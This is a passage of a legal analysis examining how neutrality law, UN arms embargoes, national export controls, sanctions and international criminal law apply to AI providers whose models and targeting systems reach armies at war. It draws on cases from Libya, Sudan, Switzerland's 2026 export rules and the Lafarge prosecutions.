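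Suppose another foreign state, D, has already unlawfully armed C's rebels. On the invitation view, N may still help C's government. Under the 1975 resolution, N may do so only in compliance with the UN Charter and other international law. If D has instead armed C's government, N has no right to respond with force on the rebels' behalf. The International Court of Justice ruled out collective armed responses to anything less than an armed attack, but it did not decide what milder countermeasures might be lawful.

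### What UN arms embargoes cover

A Security Council embargo overrides an invitation, just as it overrides neutrality. It also covers private trade, because the usual wording requires all states to stop supplies "by their nationals or from their territories". This settles a question that neutrality law leaves uncertain. If N's provider serves an embargoed army from a data centre in M, both N and M must act to stop it.

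Embargoes typically cover "arms and related materiel of all types", including military equipment and spare parts. The resolutions on Sudan and Libya do not mention software or AI. Product (b) probably counts as military equipment because its engineers designed it for combat, and many national lists of military goods include specially designed software. Product (a) is harder to include unless "related" refers to how an army uses a product as well as to its design. Scholars have much the same disagreement over war material.

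The provisions on assistance fit AI services better, but their scope varies. Resolution 1556 of 2004, on Darfur in western Sudan, covers technical training and assistance related to the supply, manufacture, maintenance or use of the listed items. An engineer who connects a model to a rocket launcher is assisting with the use of a weapon. Resolution 1970 of 2011, on Libya, also covers "other assistance, related to military activities", which could include providing a general model that a headquarters uses to plan an offensive, even if the model is not connected to any particular weapon.

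The best-known UN report of an AI weapon in a civil war also concerns Libya. In March 2021 the UN's panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against the retreating troops of their rival, Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that these drones were programmed to attack targets without a data connection to their operators. It did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone on its own, and the manufacturer said that a human operator had to approve each attack. Turkey was helping a UN-recognised government at that government's request, but the panel still treated Turkey's deliveries as breaches of the embargo.

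After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, the Security Council did not impose an embargo. The General Assembly called on states that June to prevent the flow of arms into the country, but it could not bind them. A provider's home state therefore had to rely on its own export law and the rule of non-intervention. It also had to consider who could speak for Myanmar, because the overthrown government's ambassador kept the country's UN seat for years after the coup.

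### Sudan and satellite internet

In April 2023, war broke out in Sudan between the army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. The UN embargo covers only Darfur. The Council first applied it in 2004 to non-governmental forces there, including the Janjaweed militias from which the RSF later grew, and in 2005 extended it to all the belligerents in the region. The Council renewed these measures again in September 2025.

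This geographical limit makes more sense for lorries than for software. A state that sells drones to the army in Port Sudan, on the other side of the country, does not break the embargo as long as the drones stay out of Darfur. But the buyer of a targeting system can use it anywhere with a network connection. If N's provider sold product (b) to the army in Port Sudan and officers there used it to direct strikes in Darfur, it would be strange to treat the product as outside the region. N could require the provider to block such use, though the provider might not be able to tell where the targets were.

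Both sides have had foreign support. In January 2024 the UN panel of experts on Sudan said that allegations that the United Arab Emirates had sent weapons to the RSF through eastern Chad were credible. The Emirates denied them. The army has used Iranian-made drones. Sudan took the Emirates to the International Court of Justice in 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide, but the Court removed the case from its list that May for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts. On the invitation view, the army's foreign suppliers are in a better legal position than the RSF's if Burhan's administration counts as the government, though he seized power in a 2021 coup. Under the 1975 resolution, neither side should have received this support.

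Satellite internet is the clearest case so far of a private digital service reaching an armed group in Sudan's civil war. In February 2024 a communications blackout cut off most of the country, and each side blamed the other. Traders smuggled in terminals for Starlink, the US company SpaceX's satellite service, which had no licence to operate in Sudan. Units of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) used the terminals, and civilians in RSF areas often paid fighters for a connection so they could contact relatives and receive money. When SpaceX said it would cut off users in countries where it had no licence, dozens of aid and human rights organisations asked it to keep the service running in Sudan.

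Consumer terminals are not designed as military equipment, and SpaceX did not deliver them to the RSF. But each terminal works only while the company provides the connection, so the company remains involved after a smuggler sells one. The embargo on Darfur might cover the service if an RSF unit used it to control armed drones, because the company would then be assisting the use of a weapon. The embargo would be much harder to apply if a commander used a terminal for payroll and villagers used it for banking the same day.

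Cutting off a whole region would have hurt civilians most, but a company may have narrower options. In October 2025 SpaceX said that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. It could evidently disable terminals by location there, but this would not separate fighters from civilians who share a terminal. An AI provider with named accounts might be better able to tell them apart, unless the fighters use someone else's account or run an open-weight model on their own computers.

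There is much less evidence that either side in Sudan has used AI than that they have used drones and satellite links. The BBC reported in October 2023 that an anonymous TikTok account had apparently used voice cloning to impersonate the former president, Omar al-Bashir, but could not establish who ran it. Propaganda of this kind would not normally count as arms or related materiel, whoever made it.

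### When a foreign state enters C's war

If D sends troops to help C's government against the rebels, no two states are fighting each other, so the conflict remains non-international and N still has no duties of neutrality. If D's troops fight C's army, there are two conflicts at once. The International Court of Justice took this approach in 1986, when it applied the law of civil wars to the fighting between the contras and the Nicaraguan government, and the law of international conflicts to American actions against Nicaragua.

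D might also turn the civil war into an international conflict without sending troops. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 1999 that a war between a government and rebels becomes international if a foreign state has "overall control" of the rebels. Paying and equipping them is not enough, because the state must also help to organise, coordinate or plan their military operations. If D gave the rebels a copy of a targeting system and left them to use it, D would probably not meet this test. If D's officers ran the system and sent the rebels a list of targets every morning, they would be helping to plan operations, and the case for an international conflict would be much stronger.

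On the invitation view, N could give C's army product (b) while C was fighting only rebels. Once D also went to war with C, N could make the same gift under the mandatory view of neutrality only if it could justify it as a countermeasure. N could hardly claim that the system was only for use against the rebels, because C's army would use the same maps and headquarters in both wars.

The rules for the provider's own sales would depend on the customer. On the narrower reading of the 1907 conventions, N could let the provider sell to the armies of both C and D. N would still have reason to stop it from selling to the rebels, because C's war with D would not give outsiders a right to arm C's opponents at home. If D bought the system and passed it on to the rebels, N would need to know the system's final destination to apply the right rule.

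## Export controls and sanctions on AI services

Neutrality law binds governments, but an AI provider has to obey national law. Export controls are the main way governments decide whom a company may supply. They require the company to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, and exporting without one is usually a crime. Sanctions restrict dealings with a particular country, company or person, and often cover services as well as goods.

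Licensing makes it harder to separate the state's conduct from private trade. In 1907, a neutral government could simply leave private arms sales alone. If N requires a licence for such sales, its officials have to grant or refuse each application. Lawyers dispute whether granting a licence makes N the supplier, but a refusal is plainly N's own restriction, and N must apply its restrictions impartially. If N licenses its provider's sale to A but refuses the same sale to B, it risks breaching that duty even if granting a licence does not make it the supplier. Officials also learn from the applications who the customer is and what it wants the product for, so N could hardly claim ignorance later.

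### Switzerland's ban on arms exports to the United States

Anyone who exports war materiel from Switzerland needs a licence under the War Materiel Act, and officials must respect international law, including neutrality law, when they decide whether to grant one. Article 22a(2)(a) also bans them from approving exports to a country involved in an internal or international armed conflict. *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026), a fact sheet from the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA), explains that this ban is stricter than neutrality law because it covers civil wars and applies even if the goods have no bearing on the fighting. Neutrality law alone would let a Swiss company sell equipment for ground troops to a country that was fighting only at sea.

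The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, took two weeks to classify the fighting as a war that triggered neutrality law. The Social Democrats criticised the hesitation (Marjanović, 2026, *Federal Council has made up its mind*). The Swiss foreign ministry holds that neutrality law applies only to fighting of some duration and intensity. This threshold is higher than the ICRC's test for humanitarian law, so humanitarian law could apply to a war involving an AI provider's customer for days or weeks before the Swiss government applied neutrality law.

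On 20 March, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Iran conflict* (2026) that it could not license exports of war materiel to any country involved in the conflict while it lasted. The decision mainly affected the United States, for which officials had issued no new licences since 28 February. Neither Israel nor Iran had received definitive licences for years.

Companies could keep using their existing licences for exports to the United States, because the government judged that these had no relevance to the war then. A group of experts from three ministries now regularly reviews those exports, along with dual-use goods, certain military goods such as training aircraft and simulators, and uncontrolled goods affected by the sanctions against Iran. Walder Wyss' *Switzerland Tightens Export Controls on Defence-Related Goods in Light of Iran Conflict* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes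 exports of dual-use and special military goods as still permissible in principle. Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US* reports that Evelyne Schmid, the legal scholar who defends optional neutrality, pointed out that the authorities could also suspend or revoke existing licences. Swissmem, an industry association, thought the government had acted prematurely. But Reuters notes that Switzerland had also banned weapons exports to the countries involved in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

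Keeping the old licences is reasonable for goods whose use officials can predict, but it would be harder to defend for an AI service. An American agency might buy a subscription for office work in January and use it to sort intercepted messages in March, with no new shipment to trigger a review.

The government has also had to consider whether a service was compatible with neutrality. During the war, the state-owned company Ruag was destroying munitions for the US Army, and according to SRF's *Iran-Krieg*, the defence ministry saw no problem. That view is easy to accept because destroying an army's ammunition hardly helps it to fight. Maintaining the same army's targeting software would help it to fight, so a company that did this could not expect the same answer.

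The ban on new licences probably still applied in early December 2026. The United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire in mid-June, but American forces were attacking again by early July, according to *US-Militär greift Iran wieder an* (Frank, 2026). *Federal Council strengthens export controls toward the United States on neutrality grounds*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, lists no revocation date. Because the government tied the ban to the duration of the conflict, a lasting peace would remove its basis without any change in the law.

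### The two Swiss votes of 2026

On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected the Neutrality Initiative by 70.15 percent to 29.85 percent. Besides limiting sanctions, the initiative would have barred Switzerland from cooperating with military alliances unless it was under attack or an attack was imminent, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. Federal Councillor Ignazio Cassis called the result "not a vote against neutrality", according to the FDFA. The main consequence for an AI provider is that the Swiss government can still adopt EU sanctions on a belligerent, including any that cover digital services, without waiting for the United Nations.

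On 29 November, 54.3 percent of Swiss voters approved a revision of the War Materiel Act. Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) reports that it lifts the ban on exports to countries at war for 36 partner states, which include most of Europe, Canada, Japan and the United States. The reform followed a dispute over Switzerland's refusal to let Germany pass on Swiss ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft gun to Ukraine. According to Swissinfo, European customers became wary of weapons with such restrictions. About 80 percent of Swiss military exports go to other European countries.

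The new text of the *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), from the Bundesversammlung (the Swiss parliament), requires officials to approve war materiel exports to partner states unless circumstances are extraordinary and Switzerland's foreign, neutrality or security policy interests require a refusal. A separate article lets the government depart from the licensing criteria for other countries, also only in extraordinary circumstances. SP Schweiz's *Revision des Kriegsmaterialgesetzes* (2025), a Social Democratic fact sheet on the bill, called the conditions for using this power vague and objected that it would extend even to states in a civil war. An earlier draft would also have exempted partner states from the bans that protect human rights and civilians. According to the committee papers in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2025), the lower house's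 security committee proposed dropping that exemption and adding neutrality to the grounds for refusal.

If this text had been in force in March 2026, the United States would have been entitled to approval by default, while Iran would have faced a complete ban. That looks much like the one-sided restriction the Hague rules forbid.

The Swiss government maintains that neutrality law still applies. In explaining the reform, it wrote that it could not use its power to depart from the export criteria for exports that would breach neutrality. The EDA says more broadly that Switzerland's international duties remain the same when parliament or the voters change the statute. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026), a partner state at war may receive war materiel only if it does not use the materiel in that war.

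This last condition is not in the new article, so it presumably rests on the Act's general requirement to respect international law. It would be hard to enforce for software, because an army that received a targeting system for exercises could use the same copy in combat. The duty of impartiality may be as strict as before, but officials will need a reason to refuse a partner state, whereas under the old text they only had to establish that it was at war.

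The Federal Council decides when the revised Act takes effect, and *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport* (Bernet, 2026) describes its practical application as still open. Direct deliveries to Ukraine will remain illegal, according to *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten). Ukraine may still benefit indirectly, because foreign buyers will no longer always have to promise not to pass Swiss weapons on.

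### How far Swiss law reaches software and services

The War Materiel Act regulates equipment built for combat and also contracts that transfer intellectual property or know-how related to war materiel. A software licence grants rights in intellectual property, so a contract for product (b), the targeting system, could fall under the Act even if the customer receives no physical goods. But companies need no specific licence to transfer such know-how to partner states, and the United States was already on the list of those states when the Iran war began. The March announcement concerned goods, so it left some doubt about whether a Swiss engineer could still teach an American contractor how to improve a targeting system.

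The Goods Control Act covers dual-use items and military goods that are not war materiel. Its definition of goods includes software and technology, so emailing a controlled program abroad can be an export. It is less clear that a foreign customer who sends prompts to a model hosted in Zurich receives an export.

A third statute, the Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad, in force since 2015, covers some of what these two leave out. Its scope extends beyond bodyguards and mercenaries to companies that provide operational or logistical support to foreign armed forces, maintain weapons systems, train soldiers or gather intelligence. A company must declare such work to the foreign ministry in advance, and the ministry can forbid it if it conflicts with the Act's aims, which include preserving Swiss neutrality.

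The ministry applied this law to the aircraft maker Pilatus in June 2019. Pilatus had sold PC-21 training aircraft to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which were fighting in Yemen, and was providing technical support and spare parts. The ministry classified this as logistical support for armed forces and gave the company three months to withdraw from both countries. It found the work incompatible with Swiss foreign policy and did not rule on neutrality law. Pilatus appealed, and the government has since revised the ordinance that implements the Act. The decision therefore shows how broadly the Act can be applied, but it is weaker evidence of what officials would decide today.

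Even so, the case fits AI services well, because the export of an aircraft and the later work on it fell under different laws, and the ministry could stop the work years after delivery. An engineer in Geneva who adjusts product (b) every week for A's army is maintaining a military system for a foreign force, probably more directly than a supplier of spare parts for training aircraft. An ordinary subscription to product (a), the general model, is much harder to call logistical support unless the provider adapts the model for the army or advises soldiers on using it.

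### The United States

American export law does not require officials to treat belligerents equally. Its main rules are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items and services.

The US Commerce Department has focused its AI export controls on chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to many other countries. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

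The US Commerce Department has been less consistent about model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Under the ordinary controls, which did not depend on that rule, sending unpublished weights abroad is still an export and needs a licence if the recipient is, for example, the Russian army. The restrictions on the Chinese military are narrower because the general rule on military users in China covers only listed items, although a stricter rule applies to military intelligence.

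A subscription is different because the weights stay on the provider's servers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that providing computing capacity is a service and not in itself an export of the software or technology involved. An officer abroad may therefore be able to use an American model without causing a controlled export, unless its answers contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a listed weapon part. The House of Representatives passed bills in September 2024 and January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators doubted whether existing law covered it.

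The Commerce regulations cover some services by regulating the people who provide them. A US citizen or company needs a licence to support military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Iran, even if no controlled item is transferred. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that this requirement could apply to training an AI model for a company headquartered in China, if the provider knew that the model would serve military intelligence or help to make weapons of mass destruction. But an ordinary infantry unit isn't necessarily a military-intelligence user, so the rule leaves out much of what an army does.

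For product (b), the State Department's rules matter more. They require approval for a "defense service", which includes helping foreigners develop, maintain, modify or use a military item, whether in the United States or abroad. An American engineer who adjusted a targeting system for A's army would need approval for the work as well as for the software. The definition also covers military training of foreign forces, so a course that taught A's officers to plan attacks with a general model might need approval.

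Sanctions restrict some subscriptions that export controls do not cover. American companies may not provide services to Iran, with exceptions such as those for personal communications, so they could not sell an Iranian officer access to a model even if no software left the country. In June 2024 the Treasury also barred American companies from providing Russia with IT consultancy, IT support and cloud services for certain business and design software.

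American export controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. If N's provider runs its models on American chips, the United States may have exported them on the condition that B's army cannot use the chips. In that case the provider is obeying American law, and N itself has imposed no restriction on B. On the wider reading of Article 9(2), which requires a state to keep private owners of communications equipment impartial, N might have to object to the restriction if it regards the service as communications. N could do little in practice, because the provider would risk losing its supply of chips.

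### The European Union

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation treats the electronic transmission of listed software as an export. This includes making the software available to people outside the EU, so it covers a customer there downloading it from a server in Ireland. A customer who only sends prompts to that server never receives the software, and it is unclear whether giving them access to a running copy counts as an export.

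General-purpose models had no entry of their own on the EU's control list when the Commission updated it in late 2025. The regulation can still require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer's country is under an arms embargo and the item is for "military end-use", which mainly means building the item into weapons or using it to develop, produce or maintain them. An army that used a model to help design a missile might come within this definition, but one that used it to summarise intelligence reports probably would not, even though the summaries could matter more to the war.

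The regulation likewise covers engineering support and other technical assistance, including advice by telephone or online, only if it relates to a listed dual-use item and serves a prohibited purpose such as military end-use in an embargoed country. This rule does not cover help with an unlisted general model.

Product (b) falls more clearly under the EU's rules on military exports, which member states apply through their own licensing systems. The common military list includes software specially designed for military use in command, communications, control and intelligence. This entry was written for older command systems, but it describes a targeting-support system fairly well. Member states assess licence applications against eight common criteria, including respect for humanitarian law and the effect on existing conflicts, but none of the criteria requires them to treat both sides of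 a war alike.

EU sanctions can be much broader than these controls. The EU arms embargo on Sudan includes technical assistance related to military activities and covers the whole country, whereas the UN embargo covers only Darfur. In October 2025, the EU's nineteenth sanctions package against Russia banned providing AI services and high-performance computing to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. This ban covers subscriptions whether or not software has crossed a border, and it applies to ordinary business use as well as military use. The EU has no equivalent ban for Ukraine.

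### The Arms Trade Treaty and China

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, does not mention software or AI. It covers eight categories of weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and small arms, along with their ammunition and certain parts. A targeting program installed in a tank would be transferred with it, but the treaty does not cover software downloaded separately, a subscription, rented computing or an engineer's advice. Parties may apply the treaty more widely. Switzerland, China and all EU members are parties, but the United States signed the treaty without ratifying it and announced in 2019 that it no longer intended to join.

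Where the treaty does apply, its rules are based on the risk of harm and do not require equal treatment. A party may not authorise a transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, it must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. If N found such a risk with A's army but not with B's, the treaty would require N to treat the two differently. On a strict view of impartiality, N could comply with both bodies of law only by refusing both armies.

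International lawyers have criticised the revision of Switzerland's War Materiel Act as a breach of the treaty, according to the magazine article *Schweiz*. A presumption that officials will approve exports to partner states is hard to reconcile with a duty to assess each export. The Swiss government replies that it will remain bound by both the treaty and neutrality law.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technologies, so it gives officials a more natural basis for controlling subscriptions, remote computing and engineering support than a law limited to transfers of items. It does not make clear when answering a foreign customer's prompt becomes an export. China also requires permission to export certain AI technologies, including, since 2020, some methods for personalised recommendations and user interaction. Since December 2024 it has banned exports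 of dual-use items to military users in the United States. These measures protect China's security and commercial interests, and apply whether or not the customer is at war.

### Published open-weight models

Most of these controls have an exception for published information, which largely exempts product (c), the open-weight model, from licensing. The American dual-use rules do not apply to software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The abandoned rule on model weights kept this exception, so a published model would not have needed a licence even if an unpublished model of the same size did. The EU's control list likewise excludes software "in the public domain", which it defines as software that users are free to pass on. Copyright alone does not rule out the exception, but licence terms that forbid users to share the weights might.

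One argument for the exception is practical. Once thousands of people have a file, a government cannot recall it by refusing one of them a licence. Controls on publication would also burden ordinary research and, in the United States, face constitutional objections, because courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. The argument against the exception is that an army can download a capable model and get the same file it would have received under a contract, without any review by the state where the developer is based.

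Governments can narrow the exception if they consider a file dangerous enough. In 2013 the State Department ordered the American group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol, after people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. After years of litigation, the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department's rules in 2020. Those rules now control files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, even if they are freely available online. A government could write a similar exception for some model weights, but these would be harder to define because a general model has far more uses than a gun file.

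Publishing a product also does not exempt all of the developer's later work from the controls. If A's army downloads product (c) and then hires the provider's engineers to adapt it to A's artillery, the original file may remain outside the controls, but the adapted version is an unpublished military product, and the engineers are providing military support. The provider could not easily remove product (b) from the controls by posting it online either, since the State Department has maintained that publishing controlled military data itself requires approval.

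How sanctions apply is less settled. The provider of (c) might argue that it offers no service to Russia when someone in Moscow downloads a file from a public site. This argument is fairly strong if the download is anonymous and free, but much weaker if the provider also answers that user's technical questions or runs the model for them.

### The three products under different laws

N's provider would face quite different rules depending on which country N resembled. The following table covers the case where the customer is an army at war and no special sanctions apply to it.

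| If N had the law of | (a) General model by subscription | (b) Targeting system with engineers | (c) Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No clear licensing duty for access alone | Licence for the system, which officials must refuse under the old Act; separate declaration for much of the support | Publication probably free; adapting it for an army is not |
| United States | Usually no export licence, except for support to some military-intelligence users | Approval for the system and for the support | Publication free; military support needs approval |
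| European Union | Unclear for access alone, and general models are not listed | National licence for the system; rules on support vary | Publication free; rules on later support vary |
| China | Possible control as a service | Very likely a permit for both | No clear general bar on publication |

The Arms Trade Treaty would add little to the table, since it reaches (b) only as part of a covered weapon.

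In every row, governments have the most control over product (b), which is also the most suspect under neutrality law. Their control over (a) is weakest where it matters most, because a subscriber can use a powerful system without receiving a copy. Product (a) is also the one the provider can most easily cut off. A government that wanted to stop A's army from using (a) would therefore probably use sanctions, under which it can order the provider to stop serving a named customer.

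The law on civil wars gives different results. If N had Switzerland's current Act, it could not license (b) for C's government, even though many lawyers think a state may assist a government that asks for help. If N had American law, it could approve the sale as a matter of policy. N's treatment of C would not ordinarily raise a neutrality issue in either case.

### Whether favouring allies is impartial

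Many export systems divide countries into trusted partners, ordinary destinations and adversaries. If A is a partner and B an adversary when they go to war, N can approve (b) for A within days and refuse it to B without adopting any new measure. N can defend this practice by arguing that it drew up its list in peacetime for reasons unrelated to the war. The Swiss Federal Council, for instance, said it added states to its partner list because they follow the same export control principles as Switzerland. Kolb and Hyde's view that neutral states may continue their pre-war patterns of trade gives this argument some support.

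This defence is weak for weapons. Kolb and Hyde were describing trade, whereas a licence refusal is a restriction by the state. The Hague rule on impartial restrictions has no exception for those adopted before the war. N's reason for the list would be more convincing if B could join by meeting the same standard. If N reserves approval for its friends, the rule is not impartial, even though it is old. Switzerland acted on this understanding in March 2026, when it stopped licensing arms for the United States even though that country was on its partner list. This is evidence of what one neutral state thinks it must do, but the War Materiel Act required the same result, and a permanently neutral country may be more careful than others.

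Dual-use items are more difficult. The EDA recognises that goods such as drones can be relevant to a war even though they fall outside the War Materiel Act, and its equal-treatment test depends on that relevance. Under this test, N could not refuse (a) to B's army while letting A's army use it to plan attacks. N might still refuse it to B's ministry of agriculture, since neutrality law allows economic sanctions. The EU's ban on AI services for Russia covers both civilian and military customers, so it looks like an economic sanction when applied to a Russian retailer and a military restriction when applied to the army.

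The EU ban puts Austria, Ireland and Malta in an awkward position, because they describe themselves as neutral but must apply it. If AI services for an army count as war-relevant exports, these states are restricting Russia while leaving Ukraine free to buy. They could call the ban a countermeasure against Russian aggression, or rely on qualified neutrality, which would let them favour the victim of a clear attack. Under strict neutrality, and without a valid countermeasure, they would also have to bar Ukraine from using the same services for military purposes. The provider's wishes don't affect any of these arguments, because EU law requires it to refuse the Russian customer.

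In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and applications, with government help for selected projects. In the older Foreign Military Sales programme, the US government itself sells military equipment to foreign governments, often after buying it from American companies. If the customer is at war, a sale of (b) through that older programme is clearly state supply. Offering the other side equal licensing terms would not make the sale compatible with neutrality, because the supply rule forbids a neutral state to arm either belligerent.

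An export control based on how a product will be used would satisfy impartiality more easily than one based on which states are friendly. Since September 2023, for example, China has forbidden the export of any civilian drone that the exporter knows is for military purposes, and formally this applies to the Russian and Ukrainian armies alike. The effects may be unequal if one army needs the drones more or can smuggle them more easily. On Nasu's view of impartiality, that would not make the rule itself unlawful, but officials would still have to enforce it against both armies. N could do the same by refusing (b) to both A and B and forbidding either army to use (a) for operations, while leaving civilian accounts open in both countries.

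## The provider's own legal duties and its exposure to attack

The rules that directly bind an AI provider and its staff concern the harm a customer does, and none requires them to treat two armies equally. International criminal law punishes people who help commit war crimes, whichever side commits them, and under UN guidance, companies should look for such harm in advance. If N's provider sells its targeting system only to B, and B fights lawfully, the provider has not helped commit a crime. If it sells to both A and B, and both use the system to target civilians, its managers cannot use equal treatment of the two armies as a defence.

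International humanitarian law also determines when an enemy may attack a provider's buildings and staff. That depends on what each building or person contributes to the fighting, so a provider that served both armies equally could become a lawful target for both.

### What help counts as complicity

In *Contemporary accomplices*, an analysis on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Villar Orero (2026) considers whether suppliers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The statute has no special rule for software, so the answer depends on its general rules about helping with a crime.

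Nobody can be complicit unless someone else commits or attempts a crime, and an attack that kills civilians is not always a war crime. The attackers must have meant to hit civilians, or known that the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage they expected. An officer in A's army who honestly relies on a wrong recommendation from product (b), the targeting system, may have committed no crime, in which case the provider cannot be complicit. AI makes such cases harder to judge, because a system error may look like a crime, and an officer who did commit a crime may blame the system.

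Almost any kind of help with a crime can count as assistance. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists", which includes "providing the means" for the crime. Software that selects the victims could be such a means, and so could the cloud service that runs it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required the help to have a substantial effect on the crime. In a 2016 judgment about bribed witnesses, ICC judges required only some effect.

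Maintaining a system counts as help, as delivering it does. A manager who sold (b) to A before the war may have had no reason to expect crimes. If the same manager keeps sending updates after investigators have documented attacks on civilians, each update is a new act of help by someone who now knows much more.

### What the helper must know or intend

The mental element is the hardest part to prove against a supplier. According to Chatham House, the Rome Statute's default standard is "intent and knowledge", and the gravity of international crimes is a reason not to punish people who were not at fault. Article 25(3)(c) also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

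A software company nearly always aims to make money, so the article will hardly ever apply to a commercial supplier if it requires the helper's main motive to be the crime itself. The ICC's judges held in the 2016 judgment that helpers must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing their help will assist it is not enough. Some lawyers think this still leaves room to convict a profit-seeking supplier, because a person can deliberately make a crime easier without caring whether it succeeds. A contractor who, at a customer's request, tunes a system to find the families of enemy fighters might meet this test, even if the contractor only wanted the fee.

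Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers any other contribution to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the helper need only have known that the group intended to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis, partly because he had helped to get weapons to the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. Katanga was a commander with close ties to the attackers, so his case is only a partial guide to how judges would treat a supplier in another country.

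Outside the ICC, courts have usually required only that an aider know the help will assist the crimes. The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied this standard in 2013 when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, for helping rebels in Sierra Leone's civil war. Arms dealers raise the same difficulty as software suppliers. *Arms Transfer Complicity Under the Rome Statute* examines whether a trader who knowingly fuels atrocities, and may well deserve moral blame, is also criminally responsible.

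*Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* describes a scenario in which people recognise a system's biases and potential for misuse but justify using it on national security grounds. The government later uses the system's flagged data to round up members of the identified group. Their general awareness of the risk probably does not amount to knowledge under the Rome Statute, which requires awareness that the crime will occur in the ordinary course of events. The case against them would be much stronger if they had kept the system running after the arrests began.

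N's provider would know most about product (b), because its engineers work with A's officers every week. It would know less about product (a), the general model, unless it examined what A's staff were asking. It may not know that A has a copy of product (c), the open-weight model. Chatham House points out that digital technology can cause unintended harm but can also help to prove intent. A provider's logs could help to prove intent if they recorded which buildings an officer asked about and which engineer read the request.

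*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) goes further and argues that the law can treat AI developers as commanders. A commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes, so this approach would avoid the difficulty over purpose. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires effective control over the people who commit the crimes, which a developer rarely has over a customer's soldiers. The theory fits best if the company's own staff run the system during an attack and can stop it.

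### Why the ICC can try managers but not companies

Article 25(1) limits the ICC's jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings. At the 1998 conference in Rome, France led a proposal to include companies. *Of Code and Consequence* attributes the proposal's defeat to concerns that many national legal systems did not provide for corporate criminal liability and that the idea was incompatible with such a court. Some argue that the proposal was misplaced because courts can already hold industrialists responsible for what their companies do.

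Their best example is the Zyklon B case of 1946. The firm of Tesch and Stabenow supplied Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide, to Nazi concentration camps, where the SS used it to murder prisoners. A British military court in Hamburg convicted the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, because it found that they knew about this use. It acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, after hearing that he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries. A manager who knows that a customer is using a product to commit such crimes can therefore be convicted even if it is an ordinary civilian product. The acquittal suggests that a junior engineer at N's provider would be at less risk than the executive who signs the contract.

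*Of Code and Consequence* also mentions Chiquita, the banana company that paid paramilitaries in Colombia. This example is weaker because the ICC has charged none of the company's executives, although human rights groups asked it to investigate them.

Because the ICC cannot try the company, a prosecutor has to find a particular manager who knew enough about the crimes and contributed enough to them to be charged. This can be hard in a large firm, where one team may see what the customer is doing while another decides whether to renew the contract. Unless the UN Security Council refers the case, the crime must usually have taken place in a member state or the suspect must be a national of one. The United States is not a member, but an American executive could still face charges over crimes that a customer committed in a member state.

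### Companies in national courts

In many countries, courts can convict companies or order them to pay damages. The French cement maker Lafarge kept a plant open in northern Syria until September 2014 by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company, its former chief executive Bruno Lafont and other former executives of financing terrorism.

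A separate French investigation of Lafarge, for complicity in crimes against humanity, produced the ruling that matters most to AI providers. In 2021 France's Court of Cassation held that an accomplice is someone who knows that others are committing such crimes, or are about to, and makes the crimes easier. The accomplice need not share their aims, and wanting to keep a business running is no excuse. The court confirmed in January 2024 that the company could face this charge. But the 2021 ruling concerned payments of millions of dollars to an organisation that the court regarded as purely criminal, so it would be harder to apply to a national army, which uses software for many lawful purposes.

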